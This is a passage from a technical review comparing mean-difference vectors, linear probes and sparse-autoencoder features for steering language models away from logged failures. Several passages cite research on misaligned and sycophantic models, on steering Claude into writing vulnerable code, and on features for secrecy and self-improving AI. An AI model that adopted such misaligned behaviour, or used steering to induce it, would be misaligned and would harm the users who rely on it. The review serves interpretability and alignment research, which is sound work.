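Suppose there are 2,500 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component has a standard deviation of 1 and a real covariance of 0.2 with the target, so its weight is 0.2. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real connection to the target. Chance will typically give it a covariance of about 0.0002, but its variance is only 0.0001, so its weight is 2, ten times the first component's. Setting λ/n to 0.01 barely changes the first weight and reduces the second to 0.02.

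Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They trained probes to predict the birth year from the activation at the end of the name. Then they replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model now predicted the second person's decade. With the unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. The error fell to 7.1 with a penalised probe and to 6.4 with a direction optimised for the replacement itself.

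Testing on held-out data revealed the problem in Llama, where the unpenalised probe predicted new birth years worse than the penalised one. The same kind of test didn't reveal it in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate on held-out data but steering with it had almost no effect. Over 90% of that probe's squared weight lay on a single direction along which the activations were practically constant.

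High accuracy on new examples is therefore not enough to show that a direction will steer. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the model's output. In both models, the best penalty was between the smallest and largest they tried. When the target is a two-way label, such as failure or good output, a very large penalty turns the weights towards the mean difference, so choosing the penalty is much like choosing λ in Sadeghi and Becker's family. However, Emneby and colleagues studied only continuous quantities, and their argument doesn't directly cover logistic probes.

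### An error detector that couldn't stop errors

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to steer with a probe for a real kind of failure, but they provoked the failures themselves. They took correct step-by-step answers from Gemma-2-9B, changed one step to make it wrong, and let the model continue from there. The model sometimes ignored or corrected the error and sometimes carried it through to a wrong answer.

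Linear probes could partly predict whether the model would carry an error through, with an AUROC of up to 0.78. Jia and Mu used the weights of one such probe at layer 21 as a steering direction, scaled to length 1, and tested eleven strengths from −10 to 10. In the 66 cases where the model had followed the error, it answered wrongly 88–97% of the time across these strengths, compared with 94% without steering. At a strength of 10, the model answered wrongly 90.9% of the time with the probe's direction and 89.4% with a random direction.

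This null result doesn't favour the mean difference. When Jia and Mu steered with eight directions at once, the set built from probe weights changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases (about 25%), more than a set built around the mean difference. The push may also have been too weak. Sadeghi and Becker measured activation lengths of around 40,000 in the newer Gemma-3-12B, compared with about 10 in Llama. If Gemma-2-9B is similar, a push of length 10 would make little difference in any single direction.

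Jia and Mu also found that detection scores can reflect the labelling method. They first sorted the three behaviours partly by keywords, such as "wait" for a correction, and their probe reached 99.9% accuracy. When a language model labelled the behaviours instead, accuracy on the same activations fell to 75.0%. The keyword labels depended partly on which type of error the researchers had inserted, and the probe could detect the error type. Someone who labels a log with a simple rule could easily build a steering direction for the rule rather than for the failure.

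### When a probe is a good choice

The choice between a logistic probe and a mean difference hardly matters when the two sets of answers separate cleanly, because both methods give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares them on a model's own answers under good and malicious instructions. For compassion, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it averaged 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest answers overlapped more.

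These cosines are far higher than those of Mehrafarin and Konstas, whose classes were harder to separate. Sample size and regularisation may also contribute to the difference. The honesty probes used only 50 scenarios and a standard penalty, and a strong penalty pulls logistic weights towards the mean difference. Logged failures have noisy labels and mixed causes, so they are probably closer to the classes that were harder to separate.

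That study argues that a probe may be preferable when the sets overlap, because the probe then finds the direction that best separates them. Given Sadeghi and Becker's results, this is a better argument for detection than for steering. But probe weights can steer well, as they did for Lei and colleagues' robot.

A probe also provides a threshold for deciding when to steer. An activation's projection, ρ, is its position along the unit-length direction, and the probe's boundary lies at m = −b/‖w‖. Steering can be limited to tokens below m. One version reflects their activations across the boundary by adding 2(m − ρ) along the direction. If m is 2, a token at −1 moves to 5, a token at 1.8 moves only to 2.2, and a token at 3 does not move. Another version moves every token below m to the same target value.

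In Llama, malicious instructions reduced the honesty score to 24 out of 100, from 93 under good instructions. Uniform steering, which adds the same vector everywhere, raised it to 75. Moving tokens to a target value raised it to 77, and a stronger version of reflection raised it to 62. Uniform steering damaged performance on all three tests of general ability, and reflection damaged it least. The target method damaged performance more than reflection because activations from ordinary prompts lay near or below the honesty boundary, so it moved many tokens that needed no correction. A threshold from a failure log could have the same problem if the log covers only a narrow range of prompts.

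One can detect failures with a probe's weights w and steer along Δμ when one is detected. Sadeghi and Becker tried this combination in a question-answering experiment, and it met their preset standard in one of three models.

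## How can sparse autoencoder features be chosen from failure examples?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in advance on activations from large amounts of ordinary text, which produces a set of vectors. They use the logged failures only to choose which of these vectors to steer with, whereas mean differences and probes compute a new vector from the logged activations.

### How an SAE supplies directions

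An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations z₁, z₂, …, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation of h:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder weights and bias of feature i, uᵢ is its decoder vector (one column of the decoder's weight matrix), and c is a constant vector. The reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the decoder misses. Training minimises ‖ε‖² plus a penalty on the feature activations that keeps most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

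A decoder vector has the same dimension as an activation, so one can add it directly to the residual stream. Suppose c is zero and two features are active, with z₁ = 3, u₁ = (1, 0), z₂ = 2 and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then ĥ = (4.2, 1.6). Raising z₂ by 0.5 adds 0.5u₂ = (0.3, 0.4) to the reconstruction. Adding (0.3, 0.4) to h makes the same change and leaves the error ε unchanged, so uᵢ can serve as the steering direction v.

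If one steers with a single feature, the log affects which feature is chosen but not that feature's vector, whether the log holds twenty failures or two thousand. A noisy log can therefore lead to the wrong feature. Suppose a log has ten failures and ten good outputs, and 10,000 features each fire on five of the twenty for reasons unrelated to the failure. By chance, about 160 of those features will fire only on failures.

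### Choosing features by when they fire

The simplest rule is to compare how strongly each feature activates on failures and on good outputs. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of an output, then over all outputs in a set, and subtracted one set's average from the other's. They used benchmark texts, pairing correct and incorrect answers to the same question for truthfulness but leaving the sentences unpaired for sentiment.

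A large difference in means can come from very few outputs. Take three features and a log of ten failures and ten good outputs:

| Feature | Activation on failures | Activation on good outputs | Difference in means (failures − good) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 on one, 0 on nine | 0 on all | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 on all | 0 on all | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 on all | 1 on eight, 0 on two | −0.8 | 0.10 |

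Here an AUROC of 1 means that a feature is more active on every failure than on any good output, and ties count as half. AUROC ranks B first, while the difference in means ranks A first even though A fires on only one failure.

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026), a benchmark for steering image models, weights each feature by its AUROC. The weight is 2 × (AUROC − 0.5) if the AUROC is above 0.5 and zero otherwise, and the steering direction is the weighted sum of the decoder vectors. In the example, B would get a weight of 1, A would get 0.1, and C would drop out. The benchmark also showed that how well a vector detects a concept is a poor guide to the damage it does when used for steering.

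Dropping C could be a mistake, because it fires only on good outputs and adding its vector might help more than subtracting B's. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a real case, though it compares a model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice instead of comparing failures with good outputs. Several of the features that weakened most were related to helpful assistants, and the researchers found them to be causally linked to aligned behaviour. A search limited to features that fire on failures would miss them.

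Another option is to train a classifier on the feature activations instead of the model's original activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Unlike the squared penalty usual for probes, this sets most weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of features. Templeton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to feature activations on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, and used it to find a feature for security vulnerabilities. When they fixed this feature at five times its highest observed activation, Claude wrote code with a buffer overflow. Like an ordinary probe, though, a classifier can give a large weight to a feature that merely cancels noise in another, so each listed feature still needs a steering test.

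Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, chose features from a model's own right and wrong answers, which is close to working from a log. They recorded each feature's highest activation over the generated tokens and correlated this value with whether the answer was correct. In each layer, they took the feature with the strongest positive correlation and added its decoder vector, scaled by its average activation on correct answers. Steering with features that correlated with failure made performance worse, so they dropped them.

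This method raised Gemma-2 2B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 46.6% to 73.8%. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stayed at about 3.7%. Cho and colleagues conclude that the method strengthens behaviour the model already has and doesn't supply missing knowledge. If a model invents a reference because it never learned a real one, such features can probably at best make it reply that it doesn't know one.

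They also steered with each chosen feature and kept only those that improved on the unsteered model. For Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of 31 features passed this test on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only 5 of 31 passed on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, so most of the features that best predicted success on MMLU-Pro didn't improve the model's results when used for steering.

### Why a feature that fires on failures need not cause them

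*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that recorded activations and outputs reveal only how a model responds to combinations of activation values that occurred. Steering usually creates a combination that never occurred, and the records don't determine how the model will respond to it. This limit applies to differences in means, correlations and classifier weights. For example, suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, and the model's later layers use only the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect.

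When the logged failures are invented references, a feature that activates on them might only track the topic of those examples, or respond to unfamiliar names after the model has written them.

A feature's correlation with an answer can be a poor guide to its effect on that answer. Guo and colleagues set single features to zero in four models and measured how the probability of the answer changed, mostly on simple recall and word tasks rather than failures. They predicted the change in two ways, by regressing the answer's log-probability on the feature's activation at the last token and by using the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model is to a small change in its activations. When zeroing a feature had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the regression in only 17–35%.

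Those figures make correlational evidence look somewhat weaker than it is. Many of the features never fired at the last token, so the regression predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Averaging activations over the whole logged output would avoid some of these misses, but regressions on activations averaged over positions still overstated the effects.

Templeton and colleagues found a similar gap between how active features were and how much they mattered in Claude 3 Sonnet. In a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers had a large effect but was only the 70th most active. They describe the prompt as somewhat cherry-picked.

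### Choosing features by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score features by their effect without using any failures. They first multiply a feature's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores. The 20 highest-scoring tokens show what the feature should promote. Then they strengthen the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. The output score is the rise in

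(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the highest-ranked token, compared with the unsteered model. A high score means that the feature really does make the model more likely to produce its associated words.

A separate input score measures how many of the tokens that most strongly activate a feature are on the same list of 20. In the two Gemma 2 models tested, features rarely had both high input and high output scores. One early-layer feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strengthening it moderately did nothing useful, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school". A later-layer feature that promoted "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength the model wrote fluently about a girl with messy hair.

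Removing features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of associated tokens in a short continuation from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, filtering at a threshold of 0.1 raised the SAE's score to 1.9 times that of Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run at one layer and 1.2 times at another. These tests used concepts that have characteristic words. Invented references have no such words because they look like real ones, so a feature that contributes to fabrication might well get a low output score.

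We can also measure each feature's effect on the failure itself. The calibration study *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) selects features whose removal lowers accuracy or makes the model's confidence less reliable. But removing features one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is impractical with millions of features.

### Attribution on good and bad answers to one prompt

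Attribution estimates all those effects at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers, applied it to pairs of good and bad answers that a model had given to the same prompt. Take the bad answer first. Its loss L is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to it. Let hₜ be the activation at prompt token t, gₜ the gradient of L with respect to hₜ, and h̄ the average activation over many other prompts. The attribution of feature i at token t is

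δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ·uᵢ) × ((hₜ − h̄)·uᵢ)

The first factor, with its minus sign, is how much a small push along uᵢ would raise the log-probability of the answer. The second is how far the activation lies above average along uᵢ. Their product approximates how much the answer's log-probability would fall if the activation were average along uᵢ. A feature therefore scores near zero if it is active but has little effect on the answer, or if it could produce the failure but wasn't active.

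One then repeats the calculation for the good answer, subtracts the result from the bad answer's attribution, and averages the difference over prompt tokens and pairs. Suppose a feature is 3 above its average at some token, with a gradient of −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one. Its attributions are 0.6 and −0.3, a difference of 0.9. Another feature is 10 above its average but has a gradient of −0.01 for both answers. Its attributions are both 0.1, so the difference is zero even though its activation is much further above average.

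When two answers follow the same prompt, the mean difference in activations at the prompt's tokens is always zero. The gradients at those tokens still differ because they depend on which answer follows, so attribution can find features that matter before the failure starts.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two models. The first had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and they sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from it. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs from it. In each case they took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences, steered with each one separately, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Steering with many of the features could reduce the bad behaviour or induce it in a separate, well-behaved model.

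The same feature ranked first in both cases. Its associated words included "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text. In the well-behaved models, it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. Neither model's failures were specifically about provocation, so someone choosing features by name would probably have overlooked it.

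These failures are on-policy, and attribution works best on them because it estimates what led the model to a particular answer. Text that another model wrote has no such history to recover. In the study, attribution found more useful features than activation differences did, but this comparison is less helpful for someone with a log because the differences were between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one, not between bad and good answers.

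Guo and colleagues provide a closer comparison, though again not on failures. They used several rules to choose up to ten features per task, then removed those features on held-out prompts. Removing sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than removing sets chosen by correlation or regression weight in every combination of model and task, and more than removing sets chosen by differences in means in most combinations. They measured how much the output changed, not whether it improved. The gradient used for attribution also describes only the effects of small changes. When they pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, its prediction was off by more than half for most features.

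### Using an SAE to clean another vector

Steering with one or a few features discards everything else that separates failures from good outputs. A compromise is to keep many features and remove only those that seem irrelevant. Because h = ĥ + ε and the constant c cancels, the mean difference splits into

mean(good) − mean(failures) = Σ (mean zᵢ on good − mean zᵢ on failures) uᵢ + (mean ε on good − mean ε on failures)

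Keeping every term in the sum, along with the error, gives the ordinary mean difference. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the k features whose average activations differed most between the two sets and set the others to zero. They then rebuilt each activation, added back its original error, and computed a mean difference or trained a probe on the results. Because the error is added back, any noise in it stays in the vector.

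They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with written multiple-choice questions about six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Success means the rise in the share of answers showing the desired behaviour, over 50 prompts per behaviour. Averaging their results over the six behaviours gives:

| Features kept (of 131,072) | Mean difference | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 19.7 points | 17.3 points |
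| 1,000 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 21.7 | 14.0 |
| 5,000 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 12.3 |

Cleaning helped the mean difference at three of the four settings, by at most 11 extra successes in 300 prompts. It worsened the probe's average result at every setting. Zhao and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion because they compare the best of the four settings for each behaviour with a single uncleaned vector, which gives the cleaned version four chances on the same test prompts. Someone working from a log would have to choose k on separate data, and the gain would probably shrink.

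### Why a finished vector should not go through the encoder

Computing the mean difference first and running it through the SAE may not show which features it contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a vector for accepting correction, built from 340 written pairs on Gemma 2 2B. They also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no information, and got almost identical results. The most active feature had an activation of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros, and the second most active had 36 for both.

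Running a steering vector through a sparse autoencoder's encoder can make features look active when they aren't, because of the encoder's biases. Ordinary activations have large components that hardly change from one text to another, and the encoder learns biases that offset them. If nearly every activation projects to about −80 on a feature's encoder weights, a bias of 80 brings the feature to zero. A steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another lacks the shared −80, but the encoder still adds 80, so the feature looks strongly active. Scaling the vector to the length of a normal activation doesn't help, because the shared component is still missing.

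The second problem is that feature activations can't be negative. Of the features that fired on either side of the written pairs, 51% fired more strongly on the negative side. The steering vector should contain these with negative coefficients, but the encoder returns zero for them. It can also activate the wrong feature. One feature fired mainly on the negative examples, and its vector pointed almost opposite to another feature's (cosine −0.82). Subtracting the first therefore looked like adding the second, which rarely fired on either side.

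Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the good and bad activations separately and subtracting the results. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be positive or negative. Zhao and colleagues' cleaning method has the same two advantages because it also encodes individual activations before computing the vector.

### Seven cases from Anthropic

Templeton and colleagues compared features with mean differences in a small study published in 2024 and reposted in 2026. They took seven cases where steering with a feature had worked and where one or two positive and negative examples were enough to find the feature quickly. From the same examples, they computed a mean difference at the last token and adjusted its strength by hand.

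The mean difference steered about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. It produced no useful steering at any tested strength in the other five: secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

The comparison included only cases in which the feature had worked, so the mean difference could not come out ahead. A fair test would also include behaviours for which no feature worked, since some of those might have a good mean difference. The examples were also prompts about a concept rather than failures. Templeton and colleagues add that with more examples, other methods might match or outperform features. Averaging over one or two examples is unlikely to remove irrelevant differences, whereas a decoder vector already reflects training on a huge amount of text. So the result suggests at most that features may be worth trying when a log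 contains only a handful of failures.

### Missing and split features

An SAE works only for the model and layer it was trained on, although Cho and colleagues successfully reused SAEs from a base model on its instruction-tuned version. Open collections exist for some Gemma and Llama models. Other models require training an SAE first, which takes far more data and computation than computing a mean difference.

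Even a large SAE may have no feature for a given failure. Templeton and colleagues think Claude 3 Sonnet could have orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries do, and that finding them all would take more computation than training the model did. Rare concepts need larger dictionaries, but 65% of the features in their largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. If the dictionary has no feature for fabricating references, the signal may end up in the reconstruction error, where selecting features can't recover it, although a mean difference would still include it.

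How an SAE is trained also affects how well its features steer. Ordinary training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not a feature affects the output. Kaneko and colleagues trained features to predict the next layer's features, with the last layer trained to reproduce the model's output. When steering strengths were set so that both kinds of features changed the output distribution equally, their features improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA more than ordinary SAE features did in all eight models. In GPT-2 Large, the gain was 50 percentage points, compared with 29 for ordinary features. They measured these gains against the model running through its sparse features at every layer, not against the original model.

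An SAE can also split one concept across many similar features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found signs of this when they steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment, toxicity and conflicts between a prompt and the model's own knowledge. They ranked features by differences in average activation or firing frequency, by both together, or by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the behaviour. Using more of the top-ranked features helped at first, then stopped helping or made steering worse. In Gemma, some sets that combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100 steered better than the top 100.

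*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that when features are selected by mutual information, good steering can require more than 50 of them in a single layer. Many of the selected features add little and weaken the overall effect.

Liu and colleagues remedy this by taking the highest-ranked features and adding others whose decoder vectors point in similar directions, with less weight for less similar ones. The added features raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking rule, by 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most. Such neighbours may be especially easy to miss in a small log, because a split feature might fire on only one or two of the failures.

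## Which construction works best on the same data?

The mean difference has usually steered better than a linear probe or a single SAE feature on written concepts, but a probe did slightly better on a robot's real failures. These results don't settle which construction to use, because the rankings also depend on where researchers apply the vector, which steering strengths they try and how they pick the SAE feature.

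### Ten failures per task

Lei and colleagues compared a mean difference with classifier weights on the robot runs described earlier, which included up to ten successes and ten failures for each of 15 tasks. They recorded activations from the part of π0.5 that generates arm movements. It has 18 layers and plans ten actions at a time, with one token per action. For every layer and token, they computed a mean difference and trained a classifier. They then steered one token in each layer and tested each method in 150 runs per task. They didn't test SAE features.

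| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 44.4% |
| Random direction | 44.0% |
| Picking the best of 16 movements | 58.6% |
| Mean difference | 62.6% |
| Classifier weights | 66.2% |

In the third method, the model proposes 16 movements and the robot carries out the one that a classifier rates most likely to succeed, without steering. This beat steering with classifier weights on seven tasks, but each decision took about eight times as long.

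The classifier's lead of 3.6 points over the mean difference is weak evidence that it works better. The classifier did better on eight tasks and the mean difference on five, with two ties. The gap between them had a standard deviation of about 20 points across the 15 tasks, so the average gap has a standard error of about 5 points. The whole lead comes from one task, putting milk in a basket, where the classifier's weights raised success from 19.3% to 72.7% and the mean difference lowered it to 16.0%. Without that task, the mean difference averages 65.9% and the classifier 65.7%. On another task, putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, the mean difference reached 94.0% and the classifier 68.0%.

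The two methods also seem to have used different labels. For the classifier, Lei and colleagues counted a run as failed only once the robot's hand had strayed. Their definition of the mean difference averages over steps from failed runs, apparently without that cut-off. The early steps of a failed run, when nothing has gone wrong yet, would then dilute the failure average. This may have put the mean difference at a disadvantage unrelated to subtracting averages.

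### Pushing towards failure

The classifier's weights point towards failure, because Lei and colleagues labelled failures 1 and everything else 0. Yet success rose by 28.6 points on average in the six tasks where they added the weights, compared with 17.2 points in the nine where they subtracted them. They also added the weights in both tests on a physical robot, which had to pull out a USB connector and a computer's memory module, and success rose from 18% to 38%.

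So a direction that predicts failure isn't necessarily something to remove. The researchers guess that tasks need more or less of some factor. Another possible explanation is that parts of the activation respond to an error instead of causing it. The failure labels start only once the hand has strayed, so a signal to correct course would be stronger in the failures, and strengthening that signal could help. Nobody has tested whether this happened here.

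The same could happen with invented references. A model might represent doubt more strongly when making up a reference than when recalling a real one. A probe would then show that doubt predicts fabrication. Subtracting the doubt direction could make the model more confident in its inventions, whereas adding it might make the model say that it doesn't know a reference.

Lei and colleagues tried one sign first and switched only if success fell steadily as the strength increased, using 20 runs for each strength. Two signs and five strengths give each task up to ten chances of a lucky result, so the final test needs separate runs. They chose strengths for the mean difference in the same way, but they don't report which signs they used for it. If they only ever pushed from failure towards success with the mean difference, then only the classifier's direction could be reversed. This could matter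 a lot for the milk task, where they added the classifier's weights.

### Where the vector goes

The choice of token mattered more than the choice between the two methods. In each layer, Lei and colleagues steered the token at which a classifier best detected failure in held-out runs. They also tried random tokens:

| Token steered in each layer | Mean difference | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
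| Random | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Best for detecting failure | 62.6% | 66.2% |

Choosing the token that was best for detection, instead of a random one, added 6.1 points for the mean difference and 8.9 for the classifier. Switching from the mean difference to the classifier added only 0.8 points at random tokens and 3.6 at those chosen by detection. Steering the token that was worst for detection gave 52.7%, and steering all ten tokens in the single best layer gave 54.3%. π0.5 produces a movement by removing noise in ten steps. Steering at every step gave 59.3%, less than steering only at the last step.

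Part of the mean difference's 62.6% therefore comes from the classifiers that chose its tokens. Detection can help decide where to steer even when it is a poor guide to the steering direction. With a language model, one can also test steering at each layer directly, as Im and Li did, because each test takes a single answer instead of a whole robot run.

A single classifier can give more than one steering direction. Lei and colleagues trained classifiers for a second robot model, Cosmos Policy, on activations rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. To return to the original scale, they either divided or multiplied each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. Dividing gives the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. Multiplying treats the weights as a movement in the rescaled space and converts that movement to the original scale.

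Dividing the weights by the standard deviations can give a very different direction from multiplying by them. If two weights are both 1 and the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, dividing gives (0.1, 10) and multiplying gives (10, 0.1), which are almost perpendicular. Dividing worked better on five tasks and multiplying on three. With the better choice for each task, average success rose from 35.4% to 55.4%.

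### Five hundred written concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared all three constructions, but on concepts instead of failures. The experiments used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the labels of SAE features, and steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. Each concept had 144 examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the other 72 were ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

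The test was to bring the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a fluent answer that never mentions the concept gets nothing. For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

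| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Choosing the SAE feature by AUROC on the examples, instead of by its label, greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Both results fit the earlier evidence that accurate detectors can steer badly.

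The mean difference scored well above SAE features at the earlier layer of each model but only slightly above them at the later one. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference scored 0.322 and SAE features 0.191 at layer 20, compared with 0.158 and 0.140 at layer 31. All of these scores are low, out of a maximum of 2. A vector trained by gradient descent, both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example answers, averaged 0.543.

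The benchmark's results may not carry over to failure logs. Different models wrote the positive and negative examples, so the vectors probably contain a difference in style as well as the concept. The steering test also only adds concepts to the output, and a judge can easily spot a mention of a bridge. With a failure log, the goal is usually to remove a behavior such as inventing references, which is harder to judge because an invented reference looks like a real one.

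### Choosing better SAE features

The SAE scores in *AxBench* depend on automatically generated feature labels, because steering with a mislabeled feature will add the wrong concept. Wu and colleagues say that the labeling procedure tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings, and that this partly explains the poor results.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best, using a score that penalises both missed posts and false alarms. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low values of Arad and colleagues' output score, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches.

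On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had in *AxBench*. There, LoRA scored about 0.6 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while SAE features scored 0.19 and 0.14. Prompting still worked better. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their original labels, their scores were about as low as those in *AxBench*, so the improvement doesn't come from a more lenient judge.

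Part of the improvement comes from easier concepts, though. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags, which are simple topics such as baseball. But when the judge rated only whether the concept was present, features nearly matched prompting, unlike with the original labels. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels. The procedure therefore found more useful features for steering as well as better names for them. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

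Steering strength may have contributed too. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature, using 20 instructions. Wu and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each concept in *AxBench*, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as using one strength for every feature. But *AxBench* used only five instructions to choose each strength, so its choices were noisier.

Jørgensen and Hansen make a good case that SAE features can steer a model, but they don't show that these features beat the mean difference, because they didn't compute mean differences for their tags. They also searched the whole dictionary for the 50 features that best matched any tag, whereas someone with a failure log needs a feature for one particular failure, which the SAE may not represent well.

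### The same push and the same damage

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the same 500 concepts in a benchmark called SteerScope. For each of 72 pairs, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 write both answers to the same instruction, so the two answers don't differ in authorship. They steered both Gemma models at layer 20. The table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-9B for 50 concepts in the English part of a five-language test. Ratings run from 0 to 2.

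| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +1.03 |
| Mean difference | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 | +0.35 |
| Linear probe | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.16 | +0.21 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.23 | +0.08 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | +0.19 | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.07 |
| Mean difference with shuffled labels | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

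The mean difference again beat the probe and the SAE features. In Gemma-2-2B, it gained 0.22 overall, compared with 0.09 for the probe and 0.07 for the labelled SAE feature. The probe beat the SAE feature in both models, the reverse of their order in *AxBench*. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues used a single strength per method for all concepts, which puts SAE features at a disadvantage if each needs a different strength. Changing the writer of the examples may also have helped the probe.

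However, the mean difference also reduced the answers' relevance more, by 0.38 points compared with 0.15 for the probe, while having twice the probe's effect on the concept. Some of its advantage may come from stronger steering. The probe's best strength setting in Gemma-2-9B was 5, the highest that Yang and colleagues tried for it, so a higher setting might have improved its score. The mean difference did best at 1.2, well inside the range they tried.

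A fairer comparison would hold the side effects equal, as Sadeghi and Becker did. The mean difference still beat the best detector in most of their cases, so the probe's short push is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But neither *AxBench* nor SteerScope tested the intermediate directions that often steered best in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

Yang and colleagues measured side effects more broadly than *AxBench* had, using eleven measures that included general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, false refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). They divided the loss on each measure by the length of its scale, then averaged the results. No activation method made the concept more prominent than prompting did without also causing a larger average loss.

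One of the strongest methods trains vectors at every layer to imitate the effect of a prompt. It raised the concept rating in the larger model by 1.30, with an average loss of 12% of each scale. Its concept rating can exceed that of prompting, so it might still be worth using if the effect matters more than the damage.

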